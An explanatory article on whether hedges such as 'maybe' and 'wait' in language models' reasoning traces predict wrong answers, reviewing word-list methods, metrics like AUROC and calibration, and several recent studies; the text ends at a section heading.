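# Do hedging words in a language model's reasoning predict when it is wrong?

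## Hedges, errors and what prediction means

A hedge is a word or phrase that marks a claim as uncertain, such as "maybe", "might" or "I think". Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use hedges in their answers and in the reasoning that many of them write before answering. These models often give wrong answers in fluent, confident prose, so a sign of error that is easy to check would be useful to anyone who relies on them. Since 2025, several studies have tested whether hedges are such a sign.

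Take an invented case. Someone asks a model how many whole numbers below 100 are multiples of 3 or of 5 but not of both, and the model writes:

> There are 33 multiples of 3 below 100. There are probably 20 multiples of 5. Wait, 100 is not below 100, so there are 19. I think 6 numbers are multiples of both. So it seems the total is 33 + 19 − 6 = 46. Hmm, maybe the 6 comes off twice, once from each list. Then the total is 33 + 19 − 12 = 40.

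It then replies, "The answer is 40."

The reply is correct. Four of the seven sentences in the working contain a hedge. "Probably" qualifies a false number and "it seems" a false total, while "I think" qualifies a true number and "maybe" introduces the idea that corrects the sum. A reader who took every hedge as a sign of error would have been right about two of the four claims and wrong about the reply. Readers do tend to treat hedges this way. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) draws on earlier work in which hedged wording lowered people's trust and confident wording raised it, even for wrong answers.

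The working in the example is a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working on a problem, before its final answer. Many papers call it the chain of thought, and a model trained to write a long one is called a reasoning model. The final answer in the example is one sentence with no hedge. Since a trace and its answer can differ in tone like this, it matters whether a study counts hedges in the trace or in the answer.

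Some providers show users only a thought summary, a shortened version of the trace. A summary of the example might read "Counted the multiples and corrected for the overlap", which would omit all four hedges. Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025) chose DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* because the complete traces of both were available.

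The same study also collected stated confidence, a number, usually a percentage, that a model gives when asked how sure it is. The prompt called for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. A model can hedge without being asked. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) coded only unprompted hedging, reasoning that this is what an ordinary user sees.

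The opposite of a hedge is a booster, a word or phrase that marks a claim as certain, such as "definitely" or "clearly". Some studies call it a "strengthener". Many sentences contain neither, such as "There are 33 multiples of 3 below 100", and Sadi and colleagues put these in a middle category between hedged and assertive. A sentence without a hedge therefore doesn't necessarily express certainty.

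### What hedges do in human writing

When linguists first took up the term "hedge", it had little to do with doubt. Lakoff (1973), in *Hedges*, used it for "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy", and was interested in categories with blurred edges. Lakoff judged "a chicken is sort of a bird" to be true or close to it, but "a robin is sort of a bird" to be false, because a robin is unquestionably a bird. A speaker can say the first sentence without being unsure of any fact about chickens. Lakoff's list of hedges and related expressions also includes "very", "really" and "strictly speaking".

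Later work on academic prose moved the term closer to its present use. Hyland (2005), in *Stance and engagement*, describes hedges as devices like "possible", "might" and "perhaps" with which a writer withholds complete commitment to a claim. A companion article, Hyland (2005), in *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, defines a hedge as a sign of either a lack of commitment to the truth of a statement or a desire not to express that commitment categorically. The second part of this definition includes hedges by writers who are quite sure of a claim. They may hedge to protect their reputation in case the claim proves wrong, or out of politeness, to leave colleagues room to disagree. Writers can also use boosters, which express certainty, when they are unsure. A sociologist whom Hyland interviewed wanted a strong, committed voice "even when I'm uncertain".

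How often writers hedge also depends on convention. In *Boosting, hedging and the negotiation of academic knowledge*, Hyland (1998) examined 56 research articles from eight disciplines and counted 20.0 hedges per 1,000 words in marketing and 9.6 in physics. This difference doesn't imply that marketing papers are wrong twice as often. Hyland attributes such differences to each discipline's habits and ways of establishing knowledge.

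*Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (Paige, Soubki and colleagues, 2024) reviews a distinction between approximators, which make the content less exact ("sort of"), and shields, which change the speaker's relation to it ("I think his feet were blue"). In speech, the same words can be a hedge in one context and not in another. For example, "I think it's a little odd" is often a hedge, but perhaps not when the speaker is replying to "So what do you think?" How often people hedge also depends on the listener. Paige and colleagues marked the hedges in stories that speakers told three times, twice to one listener and once to a new one. Speakers hedged most often in the first telling and least often when the same listener heard the story again.

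Still, human hedges do carry information about what the speaker knows. Paige and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment by Smith and Clark in which people answered trivia questions from memory. Those who felt they did not know an answer voiced more doubt, and a later multiple-choice test confirmed that the feeling was accurate. Language models learn from human text that contains all of these uses, so a "perhaps" in a model's output could come from any of them.

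### Three separate questions

Discussions often conflate three claims: that hedges are more common when the model is wrong, that they reflect uncertainty inside the model, and that they change the model's answer. Each claim needs different evidence, and each can be true while the others are false.

The easiest question to test is whether hedges go with errors. The test needs a set of traces or answers, an answer key and a way to count hedges. One common measure is the hedging rate, the share of sentences in a text that contain at least one hedge. In the invented trace, it is four out of seven, or 57%. If hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones, hedges predict error whatever the cause, so the test doesn't require a theory of what happens inside the model.

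It is harder to test whether hedges report an internal state, because a researcher needs to measure that state separately from the words. A researcher can ask the model the same question many times and see how much the answers agree, or examine the model's internal activity, which requires access to its weights, the numbers set by training. Sadi and colleagues conclude from earlier studies of this kind that verbal and internal uncertainty agree only moderately. A correlation between hedges and errors cannot show that hedges report an internal state. Suppose a model writes "maybe" in hard geometry problems only because people do when they work on such problems. If it also gets more of those problems wrong, its hedges will predict error without reporting anything about its own state.

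The third claim, that a hedge changes the outcome, is causal, so testing it requires an intervention. It is plausible because a model generates each piece of text from the text so far, so a written doubt becomes part of the input for everything after it. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, use the term "epistemic verbalization" for text in which a model expresses doubt about its own progress while reasoning. To test its effect, they cut failed traces short at various points and let the model continue, sometimes after inserting a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" and sometimes without inserting anything. The runs with no insertion are essential because a fresh continuation sometimes reaches the right answer by itself.

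The role of a "wait" also depends on when it appears. *Oops, Wait* (2026) sorts each "wait" by whether it comes before or after the probability of the answer jumps. A "wait" before the jump typically extends or reconsiders the reasoning. One after it tends to introduce a recheck, as in "let me double-check", when there may be little left to change.

Voiced doubt can be correlated with errors even when it helps prevent them. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 hard problems and 1,000 easy ones, a model voices doubt on 80% of the hard problems and 10% of the easy ones, and the doubt leads it to check its work. Checking cuts the error rate from 60% to 50% on hard problems and from 10% to 5% on easy ones. Yet 405 of the 900 traces with doubt end in a wrong answer (45%), compared with 210 of the 1,100 without it (19%), because most of the doubt occurs on hard problems. Training the model to stop doubting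 because of these totals would make it less accurate.

### What it means to predict an error

Hedging predicts error here if knowing whether a hedge is present changes the estimated probability that the answer is wrong. The size of that change depends on how often the model hedges when it is wrong, how often it hedges when it is right, and how difficult the questions are.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 300 are wrong. Hedges occur in 40% of the wrong answers (the hit rate) and 20% of the right ones (the false alarm rate), so 260 answers contain a hedge, 120 of them wrong and 140 right. The error rate is 46% among the hedged answers and 24% among the 740 unhedged ones, compared with 30% overall. Hedging therefore helps predict errors, but more than half of the hedged answers are right, and 180 of the 300 wrong answers contain no hedge.

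Studies often compress this into one figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a score ranks a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random correct one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With a yes/no flag many pairs tie, and a tie counts as half. In the example, the wrong answer has a hedge and the right one does not in 0.40 × 0.80 = 32% of pairs. The reverse happens in 0.60 × 0.20 = 12%. The other 56% are ties and contribute 28%, so the AUROC is 0.32 + 0.28 = 0.60. For any yes/no flag the sum simplifies to:

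AUROC = (1 + hit rate − false alarm rate) / 2

The curve in the name plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate. A flag gives one point between the corners where the curve starts and ends. Joining these three points with straight lines, as is usual for empirical curves, gives the same area of 0.60.

A yes/no flag suits short answers better than long traces. Kim and colleagues used a training set of 800 reasoning examples in which "wait" alone appears 77 times per response on average. If 99% of wrong traces and 97% of right ones contain some hedge, the flag's AUROC is 0.51, barely better than chance. Researchers can use the hedging rate instead. The AUROC still measures how well the score ranks wrong traces above right ones, but the short formula no longer applies.

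With harder questions, 900 of the 1,000 answers might be wrong. If the hit rate and false alarm rate stay the same, 360 wrong answers and 20 right ones contain a hedge. Then 95% of hedged answers are wrong, but so are 87% of unhedged ones, so the 95% figure alone makes hedging look like a better alarm than it is. The table adds an easy set with 50 wrong answers.

| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Hedged answers | Wrong among hedged | Wrong among unhedged | AUROC | Matthews correlation |
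|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 210 | 10% | 4% | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| 300 | 260 | 46% | 24% | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 900 | 380 | 95% | 87% | 0.60 | 0.12 |

Hedges separate right answers from wrong ones equally well in all three rows. The error rate after a hedge runs from 10% to 95% only because the questions differ, so it is not comparable across benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) of different difficulty. The lower two rows are close to real conditions, since the two models that Vanhoyweghen and colleagues tested got about 70% of one mathematics benchmark right and about 9% of a much harder general one.

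Medicine has long had the same problem with diagnostic tests. *ESR Essentials*, a set of practice recommendations on AI in medical imaging, notes that a larger share of positive results are correct when the disease is more common. It urges readers to check that a study's patients match their own.

The last column gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes/no variables, here "hedged" and "wrong". It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. It also changes with the base rate, as the formula in *Mind your prevalence!* shows. The odds ratio does not change with the base rate, and in every row the odds of error after a hedge are 2.67 times the odds without one.

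Holding the two rates fixed is a simplification. A model may well hedge more on harder questions, whether or not it gets them right, in which case the AUROC can also change between benchmarks. The AUROC removes only the arithmetic effect of the base rate.

### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between expressed confidence and how often the answers are right. A model that states 80% confidence on 100 answers is well calibrated at that level if 80 of them are right. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues measure miscalibration by sorting answers into ten bands of stated confidence, from 0–10% to 90–100%, and averaging the gap between each band's mean confidence and its share of correct answers.

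A model can be well calibrated without ranking its right answers above its wrong ones, and it can rank them well while being poorly calibrated. A model that gets 700 of 1,000 answers right and states 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its right and wrong answers all have the same confidence. A model that states 99% on every right answer and 98% on every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, but it is poorly calibrated because it is nearly certain of its wrong answers.

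Another difficulty is that "probably" doesn't come with a percentage. A researcher can assign it one, or can check only whether answers with "probably" are right less often than answers without it. The second test is weaker, and a model can pass it even when most of its unhedged answers are wrong. Hedged answers do worse than unhedged ones in both the middle and bottom rows of the table, but unhedged answers are right 76% of the time in the middle row and 13% of the time in the bottom row.

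## How hedges are counted, and how vocabularies differ between models

The invented trace's hedging rate of 57% came from reading its seven sentences and counting four as hedged. A program using the word list of Vanhoyweghen and colleagues would count only two, those with "probably" and "seems", and give a rate of 29%. It would miss "I think", "hmm" and "maybe", which are not on the list. The results of every study of hedges and errors depend on which words it counts as hedges.

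### Fixed word lists

A program can check each word of a text against a fixed list of hedges and return a count or a hedging rate. This takes almost no compute, and anyone can repeat it exactly. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues drew their list from research on human writing, including the work of Lakoff and Hyland. It has clear hedges such as "might", "perhaps" and "possibly", but also "should", "would", "rather", "quite", "often" and "mainly", which seldom express doubt in a calculation. It lacks "maybe" and "hmm", probably because it came from that research and academic authors rarely write either word.

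Researchers can also fit a list of hedges to the texts they study. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) kept twelve entries, including "seem", "could", "maybe" and "unclear", for about 164,000 short explanations of moral verdicts. They left out "would" and "should" because these usually express obligations or hypothetical cases. They also left out "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" after reading 200 occurrences and finding no hedges. Two thirds were plain assertions ("Your reaction is reasonable") and the rest were attributions ("It's reasonable to feel upset"). They warn that their exclusions may not suit other subjects.

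### A dictionary for each model

*SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) builds a separate dictionary for each model, on the grounds that models express doubt in different words. Each dictionary has one list of words for hedging and another for checking ("verify", "recheck").

In the first stage, Pandey and colleagues collected seed words. They asked four language models, five times each, for 50 words that an uncertain speaker uses, and in a separate prompt for 50 words used when testing an answer. They kept a word if at least three of the four models included it in at least three of their five lists. An embedding model then turned each word into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words of similar meaning. After removing outliers, they kept the ten words in each group closest to that group's average. The hedging seeds include "possibly", "maybe" and "probably", and the first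 checking seed is "check".

The second stage needs 90 reasoning traces from the model in question, with no information about which answers were right. A program collects every phrase of one to three words that occurs in at least nine of the traces. For each phrase g it computes

Δ(g) = cos(g, c_verify) − cos(g, c_hedge)

Here c_verify and c_hedge are the averages of the two seed groups, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is higher for closer meanings. A phrase enters the checking dictionary if Δ is above a checking threshold, and the hedging dictionary if Δ is below the negative of a hedging threshold. The program discards phrases that fall in between.

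Suppose a phrase has a similarity of 0.62 to checking and 0.74 to hedging, so Δ is −0.12. The hedging threshold is 0.08 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.15 for Qwen3-14B, a model from Alibaba, so the phrase would count as a hedge in Claude's traces but as neither hedging nor checking in Qwen's.

To score a new trace, the program searches for dictionary phrases, longest first, so that no word counts twice. It counts hedges and checks separately, and Pandey and colleagues combine the two counts into a ratio.

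The second stage matters for some models. With the seed words alone, the ratio's AUROC for Claude on the MMLU-Pro benchmark fell from 0.83 to 0.70. The method still relies on human judgment, because Pandey and colleagues set the thresholds by inspecting the values of Δ for each model. When they scaled all thresholds by factors from 0.5 to 1.5, the ratio's mean AUROC varied by almost 0.13. The method also works poorly on very short texts, such as the thought summaries of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which yielded so few candidate phrases that the ratio was nearly constant.

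### Ten markers and four model families

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) use one short list for every model in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, a study of training methods: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check". They score a response by counting every occurrence of these words. The invented trace scores four, for "wait", "seems", "hmm" and "maybe". It also happens to have four hedged sentences, but two of them add nothing to the score because "probably" and "I think" are not on the list.

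To base their choice on data, Kim and colleagues had eight models write two solutions to each of 600 mathematics problems, for a total of 9,600 traces. They then instructed GPT-5 to copy out every passage that expressed doubt, along with its trigger, the one to three words that signaled the doubt. This yielded over 99,000 pairs. The table shows the percentage share of each trigger by model family.

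| Trigger | Qwen3 | QwQ | DeepSeek | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maybe | 37.9 | 34.3 | 23.5 | 19.9 |
| perhaps | 3.0 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 31.4 |
| wait | 12.1 | 12.3 | 10.6 | 18.4 |
| hmm | 8.6 | 16.0 | 19.5 | 2.0 |
| I think | 7.0 | 5.0 | 13.0 | 2.9 |
| let me check | 12.3 | 8.6 | 1.7 | not in top 15 |

Kim and colleagues list fifteen triggers per family, and each family's percentages add up to about 100, so the percentages appear to be shares of the fifteen most common triggers rather than of everything GPT-5 extracted. The ten markers cover 75% to 93% of these. Coverage is lowest for DeepSeek, mainly because the markers don't include "I think", and highest for OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Including rarer wordings, which the figures seem to leave out, would probably lower coverage.

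The first three families have similar vocabularies, but they are related, since QwQ and the two DeepSeek models here are all built on earlier Qwen models. Only OLMo has a separate origin, and the hedge it uses most often is "perhaps".

Such differences can distort a comparison between models. Only four triggers in the full table, "perhaps", "seems", "might" and "likely", are on the list of Vanhoyweghen and colleagues. These four words make up about 39% of the triggers for OLMo but only 7% for Qwen3. A program using this list could therefore rate OLMo as several times more hesitant even if both models voiced doubt equally often. The actual gap would be smaller wherever a passage contains a second word from the list.

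### A language model as the counter

Kim and colleagues also counted hedges without a word list. They asked GPT-5.4 to count the expressions of uncertainty in each response and return the total with up to five examples. The prompt excluded confident phrases such as "we know" and mathematical conditions such as "if x = 0, then". An LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output) can recognize phrases that a list of single words can't include, such as "I'm not entirely sure".

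The judge's totals are much lower than marker counts. The judge found an average of 21 expressions per response for an unnamed baseline model, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the models in the study, averaged about 180 markers. Part of the gap could arise because one expression can contain several markers. One of the judge's examples, "Wait, but this might get complicated", is one expression with two markers.

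Kim and colleagues regard the judge's results as support for their markers, since most expressions it found contain one. That support is weakened by the judge's prompt, which gave "wait", "hmm", "perhaps" and "maybe" as examples of what to count. The paper also reports only a total and five examples, so readers can't check which other passages the judge counted.

### Words with more than one use

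Counting hedges with a word list ignores context. The sentences below were invented to show this, so their scores don't measure how often each list fails in practice. Each score is the number of hedges or markers counted using the published list.

| Sentence | Use | Vanhoyweghen and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | van Nuenen and Sachdeva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 1990 the tank could hold 300 litres. | ability | 1 | 0 | 1 |
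| Both outcomes are equally likely. | stated probability | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| This is not clearly a prime number. | doubt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It is not 12, maybe 14. | doubt | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The witness said, "Perhaps it was Tuesday." | another person's doubt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait, let me check the sign. | start of a check | 0 | 2 | 0 |

"Likely" is on all three lists and among the hedging seeds of Pandey and colleagues. A trace about dice or coins can therefore look hesitant because of its topic. If a benchmark has many probability problems and the model finds them hard, "likely" will predict errors even though it doesn't express doubt.

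Negation makes hedges and boosters harder to count. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva count both, and their boosters, which are words that express certainty, include "clearly". To avoid counting "not clearly" as certainty, their program ignores any match with a negation such as "not" or "never" among the three preceding words. But it doesn't count "not clearly" as a hedge either. It also ignores the "maybe" in "It is not 12, maybe 14", which expresses real doubt.

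They left quotations in because their short explanations rarely contained any. Reasoning traces, however, often restate the question, so a hedge from the question could easily enter the count.

The greatest disagreement is over "check", which Kim and colleagues treat as a marker of doubt and Pandey and colleagues treat as a sign that the model is dealing with its doubt. "Let me check", which makes up 12.3% of the listed triggers for Qwen3, therefore raises Kim and colleagues' score and lowers Pandey and colleagues' score. "Wait" is also counted in these two ways, and in a problem about queues it may be an ordinary noun.

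### Why raw counts need a length

A longer trace contains more hedges even if the rate of hedging stays the same. At one hedge per ten sentences, a 20-sentence trace has two hedges on average and a 200-sentence trace has 20. In a real case, Kim and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 100 mathematics problems, either alone or with different amounts of help, and counted the ten markers. The last column below divides their average counts by their average lengths in tokens, the words and word pieces that a model processes.

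| Input to the model | Tokens | Markers | Markers per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| With a solution, but not its reasoning trace | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| With a response the model wrote after seeing the full solution | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| With the full solution and its reasoning trace | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

The raw hedge count falls 21-fold between the first row and the last, but the text also becomes seven times shorter, so the rate falls only threefold. The model does hedge less when it has the solution, though the raw count makes the change look much larger than it is.

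Wrong answers can follow longer reasoning traces than correct ones, as Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found on the mathematics benchmark Omni-MATH. A raw count of hedges would then be higher for wrong answers, and so could help predict errors, even if every trace had the same density of hedges.

Kim and colleagues compared their markers with the rest of the vocabulary after training. The average count per response changed up to 30 or 40 times more for a marker than for a typical word. But most words in a vocabulary are rare, and a change in text length alters a rare word's count less than a common word's. If a text shrinks by half, a word that occurred 70 times loses 35 occurrences, while a word that occurred once loses an average of 0.5. Comparing changes in each word's share of the text would avoid this problem.

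The share of hedged sentences counts "Hmm, maybe, or perhaps not" once, while a rate per 100 words counts each hedge in it separately. Long stretches of algebra lower both measures. Rates from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same lists of hedging words, units and tasks.

### Agreement between people and programs

In human coding, a person reads each text with a codebook and marks the hedges in context. This is slow, but other methods can be tested against the results. Paige and colleagues coded 5,508 lines from the spoken cartoon stories in their study, and a second coder recoded a tenth of the transcripts. The two coders' agreement was 0.985 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

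Programs matched the human coding less closely. Paige and colleagues scored them by F1, which combines the share of flagged words that are hedges (precision) with the share of hedges that the program flags (recall). BERT, a small language model that they trained on the coded stories, scored 0.91. GPT-4o scored 0.71 with three worked examples in its prompt and 0.54 without. With the examples, it found 85% of the hedges, but 39% of what it flagged was not a hedge by the human standard. BERT dates from 2018 and GPT-4o from 2024, so newer models may do better. Both models worked on transcribed speech, and hedges may be easier or harder to find in written reasoning.

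Some of the disagreement is about definitions. In a sample of 100 errors by GPT-4o, 37 were hesitation sounds such as "uh", which the codebook deliberately excludes. Other cases are ambiguous even to a careful reader. In "He just hits the ground", "just" may mean that he does nothing else, or it may soften the claim.

The human coding used as the standard also contained mistakes, which even almost perfect agreement between two coders can't rule out, because both can overlook the same hedges. Paige and colleagues reviewed 100 of BERT's apparent errors and attributed 34 to the human coding.

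For reasoning traces, van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured agreement on a related question, whether the model checks its own conclusion anywhere in the trace. Two people agreed with a kappa of 0.90. For agreement between people and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the paper reports a kappa of 0.75 in the main text and 0.65 in the appendix.

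## Do wrong answers follow more hedged reasoning?

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues ran the most direct test of this question in August 2025. They had DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each answer 4,428 mathematics problems from Omni-MATH and 2,088 open-ended questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test in many subjects. The hedging rate of each reasoning trace could then be compared with whether its answer was correct.

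| Benchmark | Model | Correct answers | Correlation of hedging rate with accuracy | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | DeepSeek-R1 | 72.5% | −0.24 | 0.65 |
| Omni-MATH | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.1% | −0.14 | 0.59 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | DeepSeek-R1 | 8.6% | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.2% | −0.04 | 0.54 |

All four correlations are negative, so more hedging goes with fewer correct answers. But they are small, and Claude's correlation on the exam could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Even in the strongest correlation, −0.24, the hedging rate accounts for only about 6% of the variation in correctness.

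The last column is a conversion from the published correlations. With p as the share of correct answers and r as the size of the correlation, the gap between the average hedging rates of right and wrong traces, in standard deviations, is

d = r / √(p(1 − p)(1 − r²))

and the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This assumes that hedging rates follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, which is probably false, so the column is only a rough guide. It is still useful because correlations shrink when nearly all answers are wrong. DeepSeek's correlation on the exam is less than half as large as on Omni-MATH, but its AUROC falls only from 0.65 to 0.60.

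The models also hedged more on the harder benchmark, with a median hedging rate of about 20% on the exam and about 10% on Omni-MATH. Pooling the two benchmarks would have produced a stronger correlation just because one has harder questions.

Grading adds some noise. On the exam, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues kept only answers on which a human expert and OpenAI's o3-mini agreed. On Omni-MATH they used Omni-Judge, an automatic grader. Its developers built it on an 8-billion-parameter model and judged it by its agreement with GPT-4o (*Omni-MATH*, 2024). Ballon, Algaba and colleagues compared Omni-Judge with GPT-5 mini and had experts examine cases where the two disagreed. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of those cases (*Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, 2026). Random grading errors would make a real link between hedging and error look weaker. But if Omni-Judge rejects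 correct answers mainly on hard problems, where traces also contain more hedges, the link would look stronger than it is.

DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both date from early 2025, and newer models answer far more of the exam correctly. The exam's difficulty for newer models may be closer to that of Omni-MATH for these two, so the weak correlations on the exam may not hold for newer models.

### Single words as warning signs

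Some individual words separated right from wrong answers more clearly. For each word that was common enough in the traces, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues divided the accuracy of answers whose traces contained it by the average accuracy for that model and benchmark. A value of 1 means answers with the word were as accurate as average. The table shows some of the words with low values, along with "could", a typical hedge.

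| Word | Average | DeepSeek-R1, Omni-MATH | Claude, Omni-MATH | DeepSeek-R1, exam | Claude, exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| complexity | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| guess | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| stuck | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| probably | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| position | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| possibly | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
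| could | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

When DeepSeek-R1 wrote "guess" while working on an Omni-MATH problem, it was right about 30% of the time, compared with 72.5% overall. Claude was right 55% of the time when it wrote "guess", compared with 69% overall. The exam figures are much less certain because few answers were correct. The margin of error for "stuck" in Claude's traces is ±0.32, so the true value could be above 1.

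The hedging rate predicted wrong answers less well than the best single words did, partly because the hedge list includes "could". Answers that follow "could" are right almost as often as the average answer, so counting it the same as "probably", which is a stronger sign of error, makes the rate less predictive.

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict errors from the 25 words most consistently linked to them. They tested it on sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The Matthews correlation was 0.354 when both training and testing used Omni-MATH, and 0.229 when both used the exam. Networks trained on one benchmark and tested on the other scored 0.239 and 0.263. Adding the hedging rate or a measure of emotional tone to the 25 words did not significantly improve predictions across benchmarks, and adding trace length made them worse.

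A far simpler rule did nearly as well. It marks an answer as wrong if the trace contains any of the top five words, apparently "complexity", "guess", "stuck", "hard" and "involved". Its Matthews correlation was 0.305 on Omni-MATH and 0.215 on the exam. On Omni-MATH, the rule flagged 61% of the wrong answers and 31% of the right ones, for an AUROC of 0.65. On the exam, it flagged 66% of the wrong answers and 44% of the right ones, for an AUROC of 0.61.

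Stated confidence scored much lower, with Matthews correlations of 0.065 on Omni-MATH and 0.085 on the exam, but the comparison is unfair to it. The main text describes a confidence threshold, whereas the appendix describes a random draw in which an answer with a stated confidence of 90% had a 90% chance of being marked correct. The draw discards most of the information in the numbers. Even with the perfect ranking in the earlier example (99% on every right answer, 98% on every wrong one), it would give a Matthews correlation of only about 0.04. The exam result depends on a single answer, the only one of 140 that the draw marked as wrong. The models were badly overconfident, but this test doesn't measure how well their confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones.

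### What the warning words measure

Only one of the five words, "guess", is clearly a hedge. "Stuck", "hard" and "complexity" refer to the problem's difficulty. Of the 25 words given to the network, only "likely", "probably", "possibly" and "often" are on the study's hedge list. The others include "positions", "four", "combination", "constraints" and "per", which express no doubt.

Some of these words probably reflect the problem's topic. On Omni-MATH, both models did worst in discrete mathematics, which includes counting and arrangement problems. DeepSeek-R1 got 58% of these right and Claude 55%, about 0.80 times their overall accuracy. A word that occurred only in discrete mathematics would therefore score about 0.80 for both models, even if it were unrelated to the quality of the reasoning. "Position" scored 0.80 and 0.79. "Probably" and "possibly" scored about the same, so their scores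 alone don't show that doubt predicts error any better than the problem's topic does.

Trace length is another complication, as it is for raw counts of hedges. If a neutral word occurs on average once per 5,000 words, and right traces have 2,000 words and wrong ones 4,000, about 33% of the right traces and 55% of the wrong ones will contain it. On a balanced test set, the word's presence would have a Matthews correlation of 0.22 with wrong answers.

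The full list of words linked to errors in all four combinations of model and benchmark fits this explanation, since it includes "on", "an", "be" and "not". Only one word, "so", was linked to higher accuracy in all four. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues conclude that signs of uncertainty are more noticeable than signs of confidence. A simpler reading is that wrong traces on Omni-MATH are longer and therefore contain a wider range of words. Length can't explain the exam results in the same way, because the study found no relation between length and accuracy there.

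Vanhoyweghen and colleagues also seem to have used their test traces to help select the words, which tends to inflate the results. They describe ranking the words on the collected traces and mention no separate data for this step. Testing across benchmarks doesn't solve this, because a word had to predict errors on both benchmarks to make the list.

The sizes of the test sets also suggest that the study pooled the two models' traces. If it then split them at random, the network could have trained on DeepSeek's attempt at a problem and been tested on Claude's attempt at the same one. This matters less for Omni-MATH, which has 1,034 test answers, than for the exam, which has only 140. With 140 answers, the standard error of a Matthews correlation is about 0.08, so the differences among 0.215, 0.229 and 0.263 mean little.

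### Right and wrong answers to the same question

Comparing a model's right and wrong answers to the same question controls for topic and difficulty. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* with models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained on its outputs). They generated 100 responses per question on mathematics, science and programming benchmarks. For two of the models, they calculated how much more often certain words appeared in wrong responses than in right ones to the same question, adjusted for length, and averaged the differences.

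Wang and colleagues counted hedges ("perhaps", "maybe", "possibly", "it seems", "might", "could") separately from what they call thinking markers ("however", "wait", "alternatively", "hmm"). Both were more frequent in wrong responses than in right responses to the same question, so a hard topic can't explain the difference. This is better evidence of a link than the Omni-MATH correlations, but they present the differences in a chart and don't say how large they are relative to the normal frequency of these words.

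Their prediction results are harder to interpret. A simple classifier that used the markers reached an F1 of 0.75 for one model and 0.86 for the other. If F1 measures how well it identifies correct answers, a program that calls every answer correct scores

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

where p is the share of correct answers. It would reach 0.75 with 60% correct answers and 0.86 with 76%. The paper gives neither p nor the score of such a baseline. It also doesn't say whether all 100 responses to a question stayed on the same side of the split between training and test data. If they didn't, the classifier could have learned to recognize questions that the model usually gets wrong.

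In a later study, *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, a different Wang (2026) analyzed traces from six openly available reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. One of the tasks was H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a hidden rule. On these puzzles, traces that ended in wrong answers contained 0.43 more hedging markers per 1,000 characters than traces that ended in right ones (p = 0.0007), with the puzzle, model and trace length held constant. The markers included "wait", "actually", "hmm" and "let me reconsider".

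For a rough sense of scale, the traces of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in Kim and colleagues' study of self-distillation had 14 markers per 1,000 tokens, or about 3.5 per 1,000 characters if a token averages four characters. Adding 0.43 to that rate would raise it by about an eighth. The true percentage on H-ARC could be quite different because the models, tasks and word lists differ.

Wang had only one trace per model and puzzle, and so compared models that solved a puzzle with models that failed it. This is weaker than comparing repeated attempts by one model, because a puzzle may be harder for some models than for others. The pattern also changed with the task. In Cortes, a test of relational reasoning, wrong traces instead had more repeated phrases and a narrower vocabulary. Each model made only five to eight errors there, too few for firm conclusions about either difference.

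### Lessons, patient records and multiple-choice questions

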